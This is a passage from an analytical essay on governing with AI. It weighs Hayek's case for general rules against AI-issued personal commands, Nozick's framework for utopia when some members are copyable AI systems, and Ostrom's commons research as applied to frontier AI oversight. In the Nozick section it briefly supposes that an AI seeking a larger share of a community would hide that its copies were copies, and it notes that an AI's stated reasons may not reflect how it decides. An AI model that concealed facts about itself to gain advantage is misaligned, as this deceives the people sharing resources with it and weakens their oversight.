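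General rules also let people try things that nobody has approved. Askonas (2025) observes that the local knowledge markets depend on is constantly changing, and that people use it when they build a prototype or close a business as well as when they buy and sell. Software that learns from past conduct can rank the options people have already tried, but it has much less evidence about a new kind of shop or a new way to organise a school. A general rule against fraud or injury lets people try such ideas as long as they do not defraud or injure anyone. A system that gives everyone the command with the best predicted result would usually steer them back to something familiar.

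Research on bail illustrates the difficulty. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to compare judges' decisions about whom to release before trial with an algorithm's predictions. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 40 per cent without increasing crime. This is strong evidence that prediction can improve on human discretion. However, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers addressed this problem by relying on differences between judges, since lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed. If every court adopted the same algorithm, those differences would disappear, along with the evidence needed to tell whether the algorithm was jailing people unnecessarily.

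A designer could keep some variation by having the software release a few people at random. That would work for bail, which has only a few possible decisions, but less well for discovery in Hayek's sense, because a designer can only randomise among options that somebody has already thought of. Similarly, if predictions of judges' decisions replaced the judges, there would soon be no new judgments to learn from, and the law would stay much as it was when the data ended.

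### Disagreement about the goal

Lawmakers would still have to choose a goal, because prediction can only help them reach it. On the road with 100 metres of visibility, the legislature wanted drivers to be able to stop just in time. If it wanted them to stop with 30 metres to spare, the alert driver's speed would fall from 69 miles an hour to about 56. The right margin depends on how much people value a safer road against a quicker journey, so better sensors cannot determine it. Software that had only to minimise accidents would set every limit at zero, because it would give no weight to journey time.

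Ordinary legislation often hides such disagreements. One legislator may vote for a speed limit of 60 to save lives, another to save fuel and a third to reduce noise, and they need not agree on how much each aim matters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such a compromise an incompletely theorised agreement. Legislators who used microdirectives would have to give every aim a weight before the software could run. That would be more honest, and voters might welcome it. But it would also turn many tolerable compromises into open conflicts, because people who can accept the same rule may never agree on a single set of weights. An end-independent rule does not require them to agree on weights, so it is more useful to a society whose members want very different things than to a united one.

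Lawmakers could avoid choosing weights by telling the software to copy judges' past decisions. They would then adopt the judges' compromises and any bias. This might still be attractive where judges have decided thousands of similar cases and most people are content with the results, for instance on whether a worker is an employee or a contractor.

Another reason for leaving decisions to individuals does not depend on ignorance. When people die without a will, the law divides their property by a crude formula, with a spouse usually first in line. Porat and another law professor, Lior Strahilevitz, suggested in 2014 that software could infer from a person's data how they would have wanted to divide it. Endicott and Yeung respond that such software might also know a person's latest wishes better than a will signed years earlier, so if the purpose of the law is to satisfy preferences, it should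 abolish wills as well. They think this conclusion shows that the law has a different purpose, which is to give people the power to decide for themselves, even arbitrarily. Correctly guessing what someone would have chosen does not replace their making the choice.

Hayek would have agreed that freedom means not being subject to another person's will, but he did not want to defend freedom by appealing to that value alone, since not everyone shares it. A reader who would gladly let accurate software write their last will and testament can reject Endicott and Yeung's argument without making a factual mistake.

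### How faithfully do AI systems apply the law?

The dispute so far assumes that machines can apply law competently, and a few experiments have tested this. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and paid little attention to sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

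Their next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested the newer GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on a case in which a passenger was hurt in a road accident while riding with a friend, and the court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each side might seem, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

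These results are easy to overrate. The researchers could mark answers right or wrong only because they had chosen a case in which even the standard pointed to one answer, but many disputes reach court because the law does not settle them. Performance in an experiment is also a poor guide to how courts will use the technology. Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI* describes two American federal judges who had to withdraw inaccurate orders that their staff had drafted with AI.

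The experiments also tested a different task from the one Casey and Niblett propose. GPT-4o and GPT-5 applied existing law, while software that issues microdirectives would have to make new law by working out which conduct best serves a goal. If anything, the results favour general rules, because a machine that applies them consistently, however likeable the parties are, removes a common complaint about rules, that officials apply them unevenly.

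Machines can also make a standard more predictable without replacing it. Law & Liberty suggests an app that predicts what speed a court would call reasonable in the current conditions. This would have answered the Montana court's objection about notice. Because the app's figure is advice, a driver who thinks it is wrong can ignore it and defend that choice before a judge, whereas ignoring a microdirective is itself a violation of the law.

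### Can anyone argue with a command?

Someone fined for driving at 65 under a limit of 60 can dispute the reading, and anyone can campaign against the limit. A personal limit of 48, set by an AI for one driver at one moment, is much harder to dispute, because the driver would have to show that a different limit would have served the legislature's goal better. That would take a rival model and access to the same data.

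Endicott and Yeung explain why this matters with a thought experiment. A court wants to hand over some of its cases, either to newly qualified solicitors or to software that perfectly predicts what the court would have decided. Although the solicitors would sometimes decide differently from the court, Endicott and Yeung prefer them because they would listen to each side's arguments and give a decision for which someone was responsible. Even a full technical account of how the software reached its output would not supply a reason for deciding the case that way.

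Defenders of tailored law reply that a human judge may decide by instinct and write the justification later, and that nobody can inspect a judge's brain. Posner partly agrees. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he described a gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they really make them, and added that an AI system's stated reasons may not drive its decisions either. But even an insincere judgment gives the loser something to attack on appeal and commits the court to treating the next case the same way. Posner wants people to decide even the closest cases, where the law gives no clear answer: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

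The public could instead examine the system as a whole, including its goal, its data and its record. Such an audit might show that the software sets lower speeds for people from poor districts. Being able to detect this would be an improvement on courts, where bias is hard to measure. But the audit would rarely show whether one driver's 48 was a mistake. Guenther argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that if AI both writes the norms and steers people into following them, regulators will need a second AI to supervise the first, and then something to supervise the second.

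### Generality as a limit on lawmakers

A legislature that can pass only general laws cannot quietly punish a newspaper. It must either name the newspaper, which everyone will notice, or burden many other businesses, which will complain. Microdirectives remove this protection. A government could slightly delay its critics' permits and inspect them slightly more often, and each command would look like the result of a complicated calculation. Hayek hoped lawmakers would avoid oppressive rules because the rules would bind them too, but they lose that reason for restraint when each of them receives a different command. Commands this precise also require constant surveillance of everyone who receives them.

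Tailored law has the advantage of limiting officials' discretion. Under a standard, officials decide after the event what was reasonable, and can use that freedom against people they dislike. They lose this freedom if the legislature fixes the goal and the software in advance. But somebody still controls the goal and the data, and changing one weight could alter millions of commands overnight without any legislative debate. A private supplier would have similar power. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape language models, and therefore advise judges not to rely on them even to say what words mean.

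Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives a related defence of general law. He opposes statutes written for one technology and prefers old, broad rules about fraud, injury and contract. He argues, citing Hayek, that legislators cannot gather the local and changing information that detailed rules need, that agencies are slow to update such rules, and that large companies help to write them. He gives the example of a Mississippi law that required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small platform Bluesky withdrew from the state, while bigger companies could afford to comply.

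Dickinson argues against detailed statutes, and only part of his argument applies to microdirectives. Software that updates every minute would not be slow, and it might well gather the information that legislators lack. His point about influence applies even more strongly to microdirectives. When a company lobbies for an exemption in a statute, its competitors can read the exemption, but they may not be able to recognise a favourable weight that it gets into a model.

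Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that the damage would spread beyond the law. They say courts, universities and the press adapt because the people inside them develop expertise and challenge one another, and that AI systems erode that expertise, cut decisions short and isolate people. Their prediction is about institutions in general, but the bail research shows that some human decisions are bad enough for a machine to improve on them. Their argument is strongest where making decisions also trains the people who make them, as when junior judges learn by hearing cases.

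Casey and Niblett predict that microdirectives will spread, rather than recommending that they should, and they may be right. Legislatures could still confine microdirectives to matters like traffic signals, where nobody needs a reasoned decision about which queue of cars goes first. Elsewhere, they could keep laws general and use AI to advise people on them.

Some of Hayek's reasons for resisting anything wider hold up better than others. His claim that lawmakers know too little to fit the law to each case is already failing in some areas. His claim that free people discover things no planner would have tried is stronger, but it also depends on what a planner can foresee, so sufficiently advanced AI might prove it wrong. People also need to settle disagreements about goals, challenge decisions and stop lawmakers from singling individuals out. Hayek gave these political reasons less weight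 than ignorance, but they hold however much AI knows, and the need to restrain lawmakers becomes more urgent as AI learns more.

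## How does Nozick's framework for utopia work, and does it hold when some members are AI systems?

Nozick's framework, set out in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), applies an idea much like Hayek's discovery procedure to whole communities. The right to leave protects members, because a community that treats them badly will lose them. This protection depends on two conditions that advanced AI could undermine: some other community must be willing to take them, and they must be capable of wanting to go.

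### A world that anyone may leave

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which each person can create a world, along with its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can stay or leave for a world they imagine, and the people they imagine can leave in turn. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an association, and a world that some inhabitants are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting association that they would rather join. Stability in this sense describes one community at one moment, and does not show that the ground rules around the community will last.

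Suppose somebody imagines a world in which he is absolute monarch and exploits everyone else. His subjects would be better off in the same world without him, so they all move there. The same reasoning rules out any association from which a smaller group could break away and make each of its own members better off. Game theorists call the set of remaining arrangements the core.

Competition between associations also determines what each member receives. Suppose a doctor's work is worth 100 units a year to the other members of any community she joins. If one community offers her 40, another can offer 60 and still gain 40 by having her. The bidding continues until she receives close to 100. No community will offer more than 100, because its other members would then lose by admitting her. In a stable association, people therefore receive roughly their marginal contribution, which is what their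 presence adds for everyone else. They can give some of it away or agree to share everything equally, but an agreement to share equally has to be unanimous, since anyone who prefers a different principle will leave.

Nozick described these arguments as intuitive and did not prove that any association would be stable. For example, if a community's total benefits grew with the square of its membership, people would keep leaving for larger communities. Ten members would share 100 units, or 10 each, while twenty would share 400, or 20 each. He was more hopeful about stability because people can get more from a community than the others give up for them. Someone may greatly enjoy living among talented people, and the talented people lose nothing by it.

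The thought experiment needs one restriction, because someone could otherwise imagine slaves who want nothing more than to serve him and would never leave. Nozick forbids imagining inhabitants in ways that the imaginer knows will make them want above all to live in that world or to obey a certain kind of person. The ban also covers indirect methods, such as imagining someone whose past has conditioned them to have these desires. Nozick needed this rule only to make the model work, but it would forbid much of what AI developers do on purpose.

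### Why many communities?

Nozick's simplest argument is that people differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Gandhi, the baseball player Yogi Berra and several dozen others, and asks readers to imagine them all living in any one utopia they have read about.

People also have to choose between good things. A community cannot offer both complete security and plenty of danger and adventure, and even people who value both will weigh them differently. A range of communities lets more people get close to what they want than any single compromise would.

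Nozick thinks no single kind of society is best for everyone, but he asks how people would find one if it existed. They could use a design device, which means working out the best society and then building it, or a filter device, which means starting with many candidates and eliminating the bad ones. He compares design to cavemen sitting down to plan the best possible society for all time. Filtering takes less knowledge, because people only have to recognise what they do not want. In the framework, people filter by leaving communities they dislike. Others copy the communities that do well, so later experiments start from a better base. People can also return to an idea that failed earlier if conditions have changed, which biological evolution cannot easily do with a lost mutation.

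Nozick insisted that people must try these communities out, because computer simulations would not be enough. Advanced AI could make such simulations far more accurate and save people from joining communities that were bound to fail. But living in a community changes what people want, and a simulation detailed enough to capture this change might itself contain minds with reasons to leave.

Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that the filtering argument is a reply to people who believe in one best society, and that Nozick does not rest his main case on it. The argument also supports a minimal state only under certain conditions. If people were too timid to try new ways of living, a government that subsidised experiments might find good communities sooner.

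The framework also has political appeal because people with very different ideals can support it. A commune may require its members to share everything, and a religious community may ban books, as long as nobody forces outsiders to join. The only people who have to oppose it are those Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* asks whether he can justify restraining them without relying on moral claims about liberty, which he wanted to keep out of this part of the book. Bader thinks he can, because everyone's wishes about their own community can be satisfied together, while wishes about how other people should live conflict. But this answer will persuade only people who already want an arrangement that suits everyone, so it will not persuade imperialists.

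### From the model to the real world

Nozick acknowledged that life on Earth differs from his model. Nobody can create the companions they would like, so a person's ideal community may never find enough members. Communities affect one another, and they need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Children are a harder case, because somebody has to make sure they learn about other ways of life, and their parents' community may not want them to.

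The freedom to leave a community is also little comfort to someone who has spent most of a lifetime there before it changes. Nozick suggests that people could join under a contract that compensates them if the community later departs from agreed terms. This would help people who could foresee what might change and were able to insist on such a contract.

These differences matter because people may stay in a community they do not like. Bader concludes that a lack of departures shows contentment only if moving is free and nobody is forcing members to stay. Since moving is never free, a government that did more than Nozick allowed, for example by helping people move, might bring more people closer to the life they want.

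Bader also finds that the stability test is too easy to pass, because it depends only on what current members want now. A community could pass by brainwashing or killing its critics. It could even lock its gates if nobody inside wanted to leave. Nozick's side-constraints forbid killing and kidnapping, but he defends them in the part of the book where he argues that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. The framework therefore depends on those rights more than he hoped.

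### A member who costs more than she contributes

Suppose AI systems can now do the doctor's work for 5 units a year. No community will pay her more than 5, because it can get the same work from an AI. But she needs food, housing and energy that cost 30 a year, so any community that supports her loses 25 a year. She still has the right to leave, but threatening to leave gives her no bargaining power, because the other members would save money if she went.

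The monarch's subjects left because they were better off without him, and the same reasoning now applies to the doctor, whose neighbours would be better off without her. If they care only about what they gain, no stable association will support her. The model treats a dependant the same way as a tyrant because both take more than they give.

This problem arises whether or not AI systems count as members. Nozick deliberately left open which beings have the full rights that humans have. If AIs are only property, their owners will still choose an AI that costs 5 over a doctor who costs 30. Comparative advantage may mean that the doctor can always earn something, but it does not guarantee enough to live on.

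Many very old or severely disabled people are already in the doctor's position. They live on savings, help from people who care about them, and public support. Each could also help people whom AI had priced out of work.

An income of 25 from property would close the doctor's gap. At a return of 5 per cent a year, she would need capital of 500, or five years of her old pay. If AI systems competed for land and energy and drove her living costs up to 60, she would need 1,100. Owning her house and land would protect her from some of this increase. But property doesn't help someone who owned nothing when the value of their work collapsed.

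Under Nozick's theory of property, such people may have a claim to compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that he adapted a condition from John Locke, which requires owners to compensate anyone their acquisitions leave worse off on balance. Suppose the doctor could have made a living worth 30 from unowned land, but can now earn only 5 because all the land has owners. The owners might owe her the missing 25. However, Nozick never defined the comparison carefully and seems to have set the baseline low. Cheap medicines and other benefits of private ownership would also reduce what the owners owed her.

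People may also want the doctor's company. If each of seven neighbours valued it at 4 units a year, it would be worth 28 to them, more than the 25 that she costs. But her company would not help them buy food, and if all eight could earn only 5 each, they would have 40 between them and need 240. They could withdraw from the wider economy and work for one another, as people do now, but they would need their own land and energy. In the thought experiment, anyone who leaves gets a new world to live in, but on Earth, as Ramsahoye notes, existing states own nearly all the land, so people who want to start a new kind of society have nowhere to put it.

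A small tax could support every human in an economy run mostly by AI. If the economy produced 10,000 units per human, a tax of 0.25% would raise 25 units for each. Nozick's framework does not allow a nation to impose this tax, because *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* forbids a nation to compel redistribution between communities. A community may redistribute among its own members, but this works only as long as those who pay choose to stay, and the richest members, human or AI, will find it easiest to leave.

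There is a little evidence on how many people choose to share. In a 1978 essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises, Nozick observed that only about 6 per cent of Israeli adults had joined a kibbutz, a farming community that shared its property. The figure is weak evidence of how generous people are, because they had many other reasons to stay out, such as disliking farm work. But it suggests that a framework should not count on voluntary communes to support everyone.

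Desperate people might also give up the right to leave. A community could offer the doctor her 30 units if she signed a contract to stay for life and do as she was told. Bader identifies a conflict between two parts of Nozick's book. Nozick's theory of rights would let the community enforce the contract, while his argument about utopia requires that people be able to leave as soon as they prefer to live elsewhere. If the theory of rights prevails, people with no other offers could lose the right to leave, which is the protection they need most.

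For these reasons, the right to leave is not enough to protect people if AI makes most people's work nearly worthless. A guaranteed income that people kept when they moved would restore much of their bargaining power, since any community that admitted them would gain their spending. But it would require a state with the power to tax every community, which is more power than Nozick thought any state could justify.

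### Copies, and minds that never want to leave

AI members could lose their bargaining power too, because software is easy to copy. Suppose an AI researcher adds 100 units of value to a community and costs 5 to run. A community that is free to copy it will keep doing so until one more copy would add only 5. The community can then replace any copy for 5, so none of them can bargain for much more. Nozick noticed that the price of membership would be indeterminate if both supply and demand were infinite, so he let each person imagine only a finite number of others. Copying produces a finite number of researchers, but it can produce as many as anyone will pay to run. An AI that controlled its own copying could limit the number and keep its price high.

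It is also unclear what leaving would mean for such an AI. If it sends a copy to another community and the original stays behind, the first community loses nothing and has no reason to treat the original better. If the original leaves but the community keeps a backup, the community can run the backup, and a mind with the same memories and wishes will be back in the place the original tried to escape. A useful right of exit would have to cover every copy and include access to computing power elsewhere, because an AI can't do anything without it.

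Copying causes problems for human communities as well. Suppose that 100 people and one AI agree to share everything equally and to admit anyone on the same terms. If the AI makes 99 copies of itself, the community has 200 members, and half of everything goes to the AI and its copies. The people could leave, but they would lose whatever they could not take with them. Communities that share equally would need to limit copying or count an AI and all its copies as one member, and an AI that wanted a larger share would have reason to hide that they were copies.

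Developers could avoid disputes over exit by building AIs that never want to leave. A community of such AIs would pass the test of stability however badly it treated its members. It would also defeat the filter, which relies on departures to show which ways of life do not work. No members would leave and new ones could be manufactured, so the community's growth would show only that its designers were good at designing minds.

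Nozick's restriction on imagined slaves would rule this out. But applied strictly to AI, it would also forbid developers from training a system to want above all to help people. The ban could be dangerous, since that motive may be what keeps people safe. The same motive could also save the doctor, because an AI that cared about her would gladly spend 25 units a year to support her.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* suggests a possible compromise. Nozick lets people imagine inhabitants who all accept some general principle, even one that happens to favour the person imagining them. Similarly, the law could allow developers to give an AI a general concern for people, but forbid them to make it loyal to one company or community. Such an AI could refuse to stay with an owner who mistreated people, but it might still tolerate being mistreated itself. We cannot use Nozick's model to tell whether anyone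 has then wronged the AI, because the model's only standard for a community is what its members want.

### Walls between communities

Two writers have considered how very different communities could live side by side. Both offer conceptual schemes but no data, so their work can help people notice dangers but not estimate how likely those dangers are.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), imagines a small human quarter in a city of many alien species. The humans don't understand the aliens well enough to trust them, but they can't support themselves without trade. Hanson divides their problems into three kinds. The garden is life within the quarter, which depends on details of human nature that outsiders can't see. The world is the politics of the whole city, where the humans have little influence. The wall is the terms on which they deal with outsiders.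 He argues that communities with very different gardens could use much the same wall. One example is paying for results, which lets people hire an expert whose methods they can't judge and whose motives they don't trust.

The human quarter is a useful picture of life among capable AI systems because those inside the wall need not share values with those outside. Hanson simply assumes that the city usually keeps the peace. His scheme also requires that humans have something to pay with and can tell whether they got what they paid for. The first of these requirements raises the doctor's problem again.

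Ramsahoye uses Hanson's terms to sort possible futures by two variables. The first, cultural integrity, is how well a community keeps its way of life and passes it on to children and newcomers. The second, permeability, is how easily people and ideas can cross its borders.

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Communities keep their cultures | Closed communities that nobody can leave | Many distinct cultures, with movement between them |
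| Communities lose their cultures | Stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | One culture takes over everywhere |

Nozick's framework belongs in the top right of the table. Ramsahoye describes three ways one culture could take over instead. A set of ideas might spread simply because it was good at spreading. A country with a lead in AI might conquer the others, or use personalised propaganda to change what their people believe. Or everyone might freely adopt the same vision of a good life.

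Nozick would not have objected to the last of these. He accepted that everybody might end up living in one kind of community, as long as each person chose it. Ramsahoye counts that outcome as a loss, because people would never discover the values that other cultures might have developed. This disagreement affects how much a framework should do. Protecting people's choices is enough if diversity matters only because people want different things, but if it matters because people may still be wrong about what is good, there is a case for keeping some unpopular ways of life going.

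Measures that protect a culture can also trap its members. In a section of Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem. A community afraid of takeover can close its borders and filter what its members read, but this also hides better places to live and makes it harder to move to them. AI would make such filters cheap and thorough. Aggarwal thinks the outcome depends on whether a defence can block manipulation while letting other ideas through, which nobody yet knows. Letting members control their own filters would help, though a skilled manipulator might persuade them to switch the filters off.

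Dependence on trade has so far made complete isolation expensive. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, doubted that largely self-sufficient communities would come soon, because the worldwide division of labour had made people rich. He included human-level AI among the technologies that inspire hopes of self-sufficiency. A small community whose AI systems could do nearly every job would lose much less by closing its borders. Even a community that needed trade could allow goods across its borders while preventing its members from leaving.

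Ramsahoye would rule out interference in a community only if it let people leave, and would allow outsiders to use targeted, non-violent measures against one that refused. Inspectors could check whether the borders were open and whether members had heard of other places, but they would find it much harder to tell whether members stayed because life was good or because the community had shaped what they wanted.

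## What does the evidence on polycentric governance show, and does it apply to AI?

Nozick's communities influence one another mainly by gaining and losing members. Elinor Ostrom studied people who stay where they are and have to share things like a river, a forest or the cost of a police force with their neighbours. She, her husband Vincent Ostrom and their colleagues at Indiana University gathered far more field evidence for polycentric governance than exists for the other designs. Nearly all of it comes from villages, towns and suburbs, so anyone who applies it to AI has to show that AI poses similar problems.

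### Polycentric or merely fragmented

Around 1960, many American reformers called the separate local governments around each large city "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into a single dominant centre, nicknamed "Gargantua". Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) disputed this view, suggesting that the patchwork might have an order its critics had missed.

In their account, formally independent centres of decision-making form a working system only if they take account of one another, by competing, by making contracts and joint arrangements, or by taking disputes to a central body. Only observation can settle whether a particular set of governments does this. Two neighbouring towns whose police never talk to each other are fragmented, but they would form a small polycentric system if they shared a crime laboratory, agreed when an officer may chase a suspect across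 the boundary, and let a county court settle disputes over costs.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, gave three conditions for such a system to work efficiently. The size of each government should match the area its services affect, governments should cooperate where they would all gain, and they need some way to resolve conflicts. Overlap need not be wasteful, since agencies such as the FBI and a town's police can both investigate crimes but offer different services. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules within which the centres adjust to one another. Someone has to enforce those rules, so some officials need the power to punish. But no single office in a polycentric system has a final monopoly on legitimate force, whereas Nozick's minimal state claims one.

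### Small police forces and large ones

Reformers of the time also wanted to merge small police departments, which they presumed were ineffective. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes a series of studies that tested this belief, beginning in Indianapolis. Three small towns on the edge of the city each had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 police officers. A neighbourhood next to each town had similar housing and incomes but relied on the city's police, a force of more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. The researchers surveyed residents on both sides of the boundary because departments record crimes differently.

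The city force did no better than the towns on any measure. People in its neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often, and they reported slower responses, less help and less follow-up. The city spent $21.33 per resident overall, but the researchers estimated that it spent only $10.72 in the three neighbourhoods. The towns spent $12.76 per resident, about 19 per cent more, for a better service, and the study could not establish whether the city or the towns were more efficient.

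Colleagues repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and also found that the small departments did better. In Grand Rapids they were cheaper too. Police stopped residents at almost identical rates in each matched set of neighbourhoods, which counts against the idea that small departments win approval by being lenient. In Chicago, the researchers compared two poor black villages with three similar city neighbourhoods. The city spent about 14 times as much per person, but its residents reported no better experiences.

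A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis suggested that a police department can also be too small. Departments with 11 to 76 officers often did best. An above-average share of residents rated the police outstanding in two thirds of the neighbourhoods these departments served, compared with four of the nine served by departments with ten or fewer officers and one of the eleven served by the largest departments.

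Matching removes some differences between neighbourhoods, but people had chosen where to live, and a small town may rely on the city next door for specialist work. The surveys measured ordinary policing, which residents can judge for themselves, and would not show whether a department was ready for a rare disaster. The studies also compare small forces with large ones, which does not quite test whether many centres work well together.

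A later study of 80 metropolitan areas comes closer to that test. Two departments seldom provided the same service to the same people. The best size for a provider depended on the task, since areas were more efficient when many departments handled services such as patrol and when only a few suppliers ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

The fieldwork had supported community policing, but *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that later research found it generally ineffective and often unsustainable. The article attributes this to strategic interaction between federal, state and local law enforcement. A method that works for one town can stop working when several levels of government have a stake in how the town uses it.

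### What long-lived commons share

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed such resources on their own, some for centuries, although many scholars until the 1980s had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government or a private owner took it over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could check compliance by counting cows.

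In the early 1970s, fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, sometimes fought over the best places to fish. Over more than ten years of trial and error, they worked out a set of rules. They listed all the usable sites, drew lots for them each September, and had every boat move one site along each day. This gave everyone an equal turn at the best sites, and anyone who cheated would run into the fisher whose turn it was.

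Ostrom found no specific rule that all the lasting communities shared, but she identified eight more general design principles, such as clear boundaries and penalties that start small. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against two decades of later research. It rated 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while each type of empirical study averaged at least 3.5. Still, some criticisms were valid. For example, herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping zones as the need arises, and their system has persisted without the firm boundaries that the first principle seems to require.

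The review also coded 77 separate cases for whether each principle was present and whether users had managed the resource successfully. Communities with monitors succeeded in 32 of 42 cases, and those without in 3 of 21. Accountability mattered even more. When monitors were users or accountable to users, 27 of 28 cases succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 when they were neither. (The totals differ because many case reports left out some of the principles.) Two forests in Nepal suggest a reason. In Jylachitti, every household contributed to the guards' pay and users supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

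These are correlations, and cause can run the other way. Research on 95 forests in India found that those with a guard were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards after a forest has deteriorated. Cox and colleagues also analysed each principle separately, so a successful community that followed all eight would count in favour of each, even if only two mattered. They worked at Ostrom's university, but they limited the risk of bias by using the original author's judgment of each case instead of their own.

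### How overlapping authorities fail

The governance researchers Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel describe how polycentric systems can decay without any outside shock. Groups that are already well organised gain influence in many centres and use it to keep their advantage. Change tends to come in small steps because so many bodies must agree to it. The system can become so complicated that citizens do not know whom to blame. Deep social divisions can stop the centres from cooperating, coordination can break down, and there may be no shared standard for judging the system as a whole.

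American water supply shows how much results can vary under the same structure. New York City's system has been an international model for decades. In Flint, Michigan, city, state and federal bodies were also responsible for the water. In 2014, under a state-appointed manager, the city began drawing water from the Flint River without treating it to stop old pipes from corroding, and lead entered the supply. Residents complained, but the city returned to its previous source only in October 2015, after outside scientists and a local paediatrician published their own measurements.

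Flint had plenty of overlapping authorities but no reliable way for a bad result to change a decision. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) proposes that researchers trace how outcomes feed back into rules over time. Tracing this feedback is a better test of a polycentric system than counting its centres, and it can also be applied to AI.

### Do the eight principles fit frontier AI?

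Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, is not a common-pool resource like a fishery, because one company's use of it does not leave less for the others. But everyone shares protection from the harm that a careless developer could do. Ostrom classed security of this kind as a public good, because it is hard to exclude people from it and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. The danger is that developers will contribute too little care, rather than overuse a shared resource. Public trust is closer to a fishery, since one company's accident may use up the trust that its competitors depend on.

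The table compares the principles with the situation in frontier AI. In the middle column, a case supports a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. Where the review split a principle in two, the table gives the results for both parts.

| Design principle | Cases for and against | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the users and for the resource | Users 53 to 10; resource 29 to 13 | Few companies train the largest models, but almost everyone is exposed to the risks, and published models can spread anywhere |
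| Rules that suit local conditions; benefits in proportion to contributions | 25 to 5; 20 to 2 | Rules for AI in schools or hospitals can suit local needs, but a developer can keep the profits of a risky release while others bear the harm |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | 36 to 13 | Voters have some say where developers are based, and people in other countries have very little |
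| Monitors are present; they are users or answer to them | 50 to 13; 35 to 3 | Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders cannot easily see what a model can do or how its developer uses it internally |
| Graduated sanctions | 25 to 11 | Fines can rise for late reports, but no later penalty can recall a model once others have copied it |
| Quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | 32 to 10 | Courts exist, but a lawsuit can outlast several generations of models |
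| Outside governments respect the users' right to make rules | 35 to 16 | American states and the federal government disagree about who may regulate |
| Several nested layers of organisation | 34 to 17 | The EU and the United States have layers, with little above them |

The first principle is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear who the users are, and this makes the other principles hard to apply too. If only developers count, they could meet and agree on rules much as Alanya's fishers did, but they might choose rules that suit themselves and keep out competitors. If everyone exposed to the risks counts, the group includes most of humanity and is too large to agree on rules that way. AI systems that act for themselves might one day count too, and the rules would then need to be acceptable to them.

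AI could make monitoring much cheaper, since software can read logs and test models day and night. But the commons cases suggest that monitors are more valuable when they answer to the people at risk. An auditor whom a developer chooses and pays is in a worse position than the guards at Dhulikhel, because the auditor depends on the party being monitored.

Graduated sanctions work well in a village because a first offence is usually small. A farmer who takes water out of turn pays a small fine and keeps his neighbours' goodwill, and the fine rises only if he does it again. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, also has graduated penalties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This approach suits an offence like a missing safety report, but it would be a poor response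 to a developer whose first serious offence was to release a model that helped someone make a weapon. Even the higher fine is small for companies with billions in revenue.

### Learning from mistakes that people survive

The greatest difference between AI and the commons is in how people learn to govern them. Alanya's fishers could spend ten years on trial and error because a bad rule meant quarrels and a poor season, and the next year they could improve the rule with the same bay and much the same fish. Villages could also learn from their neighbours, including from commons that had collapsed for good.

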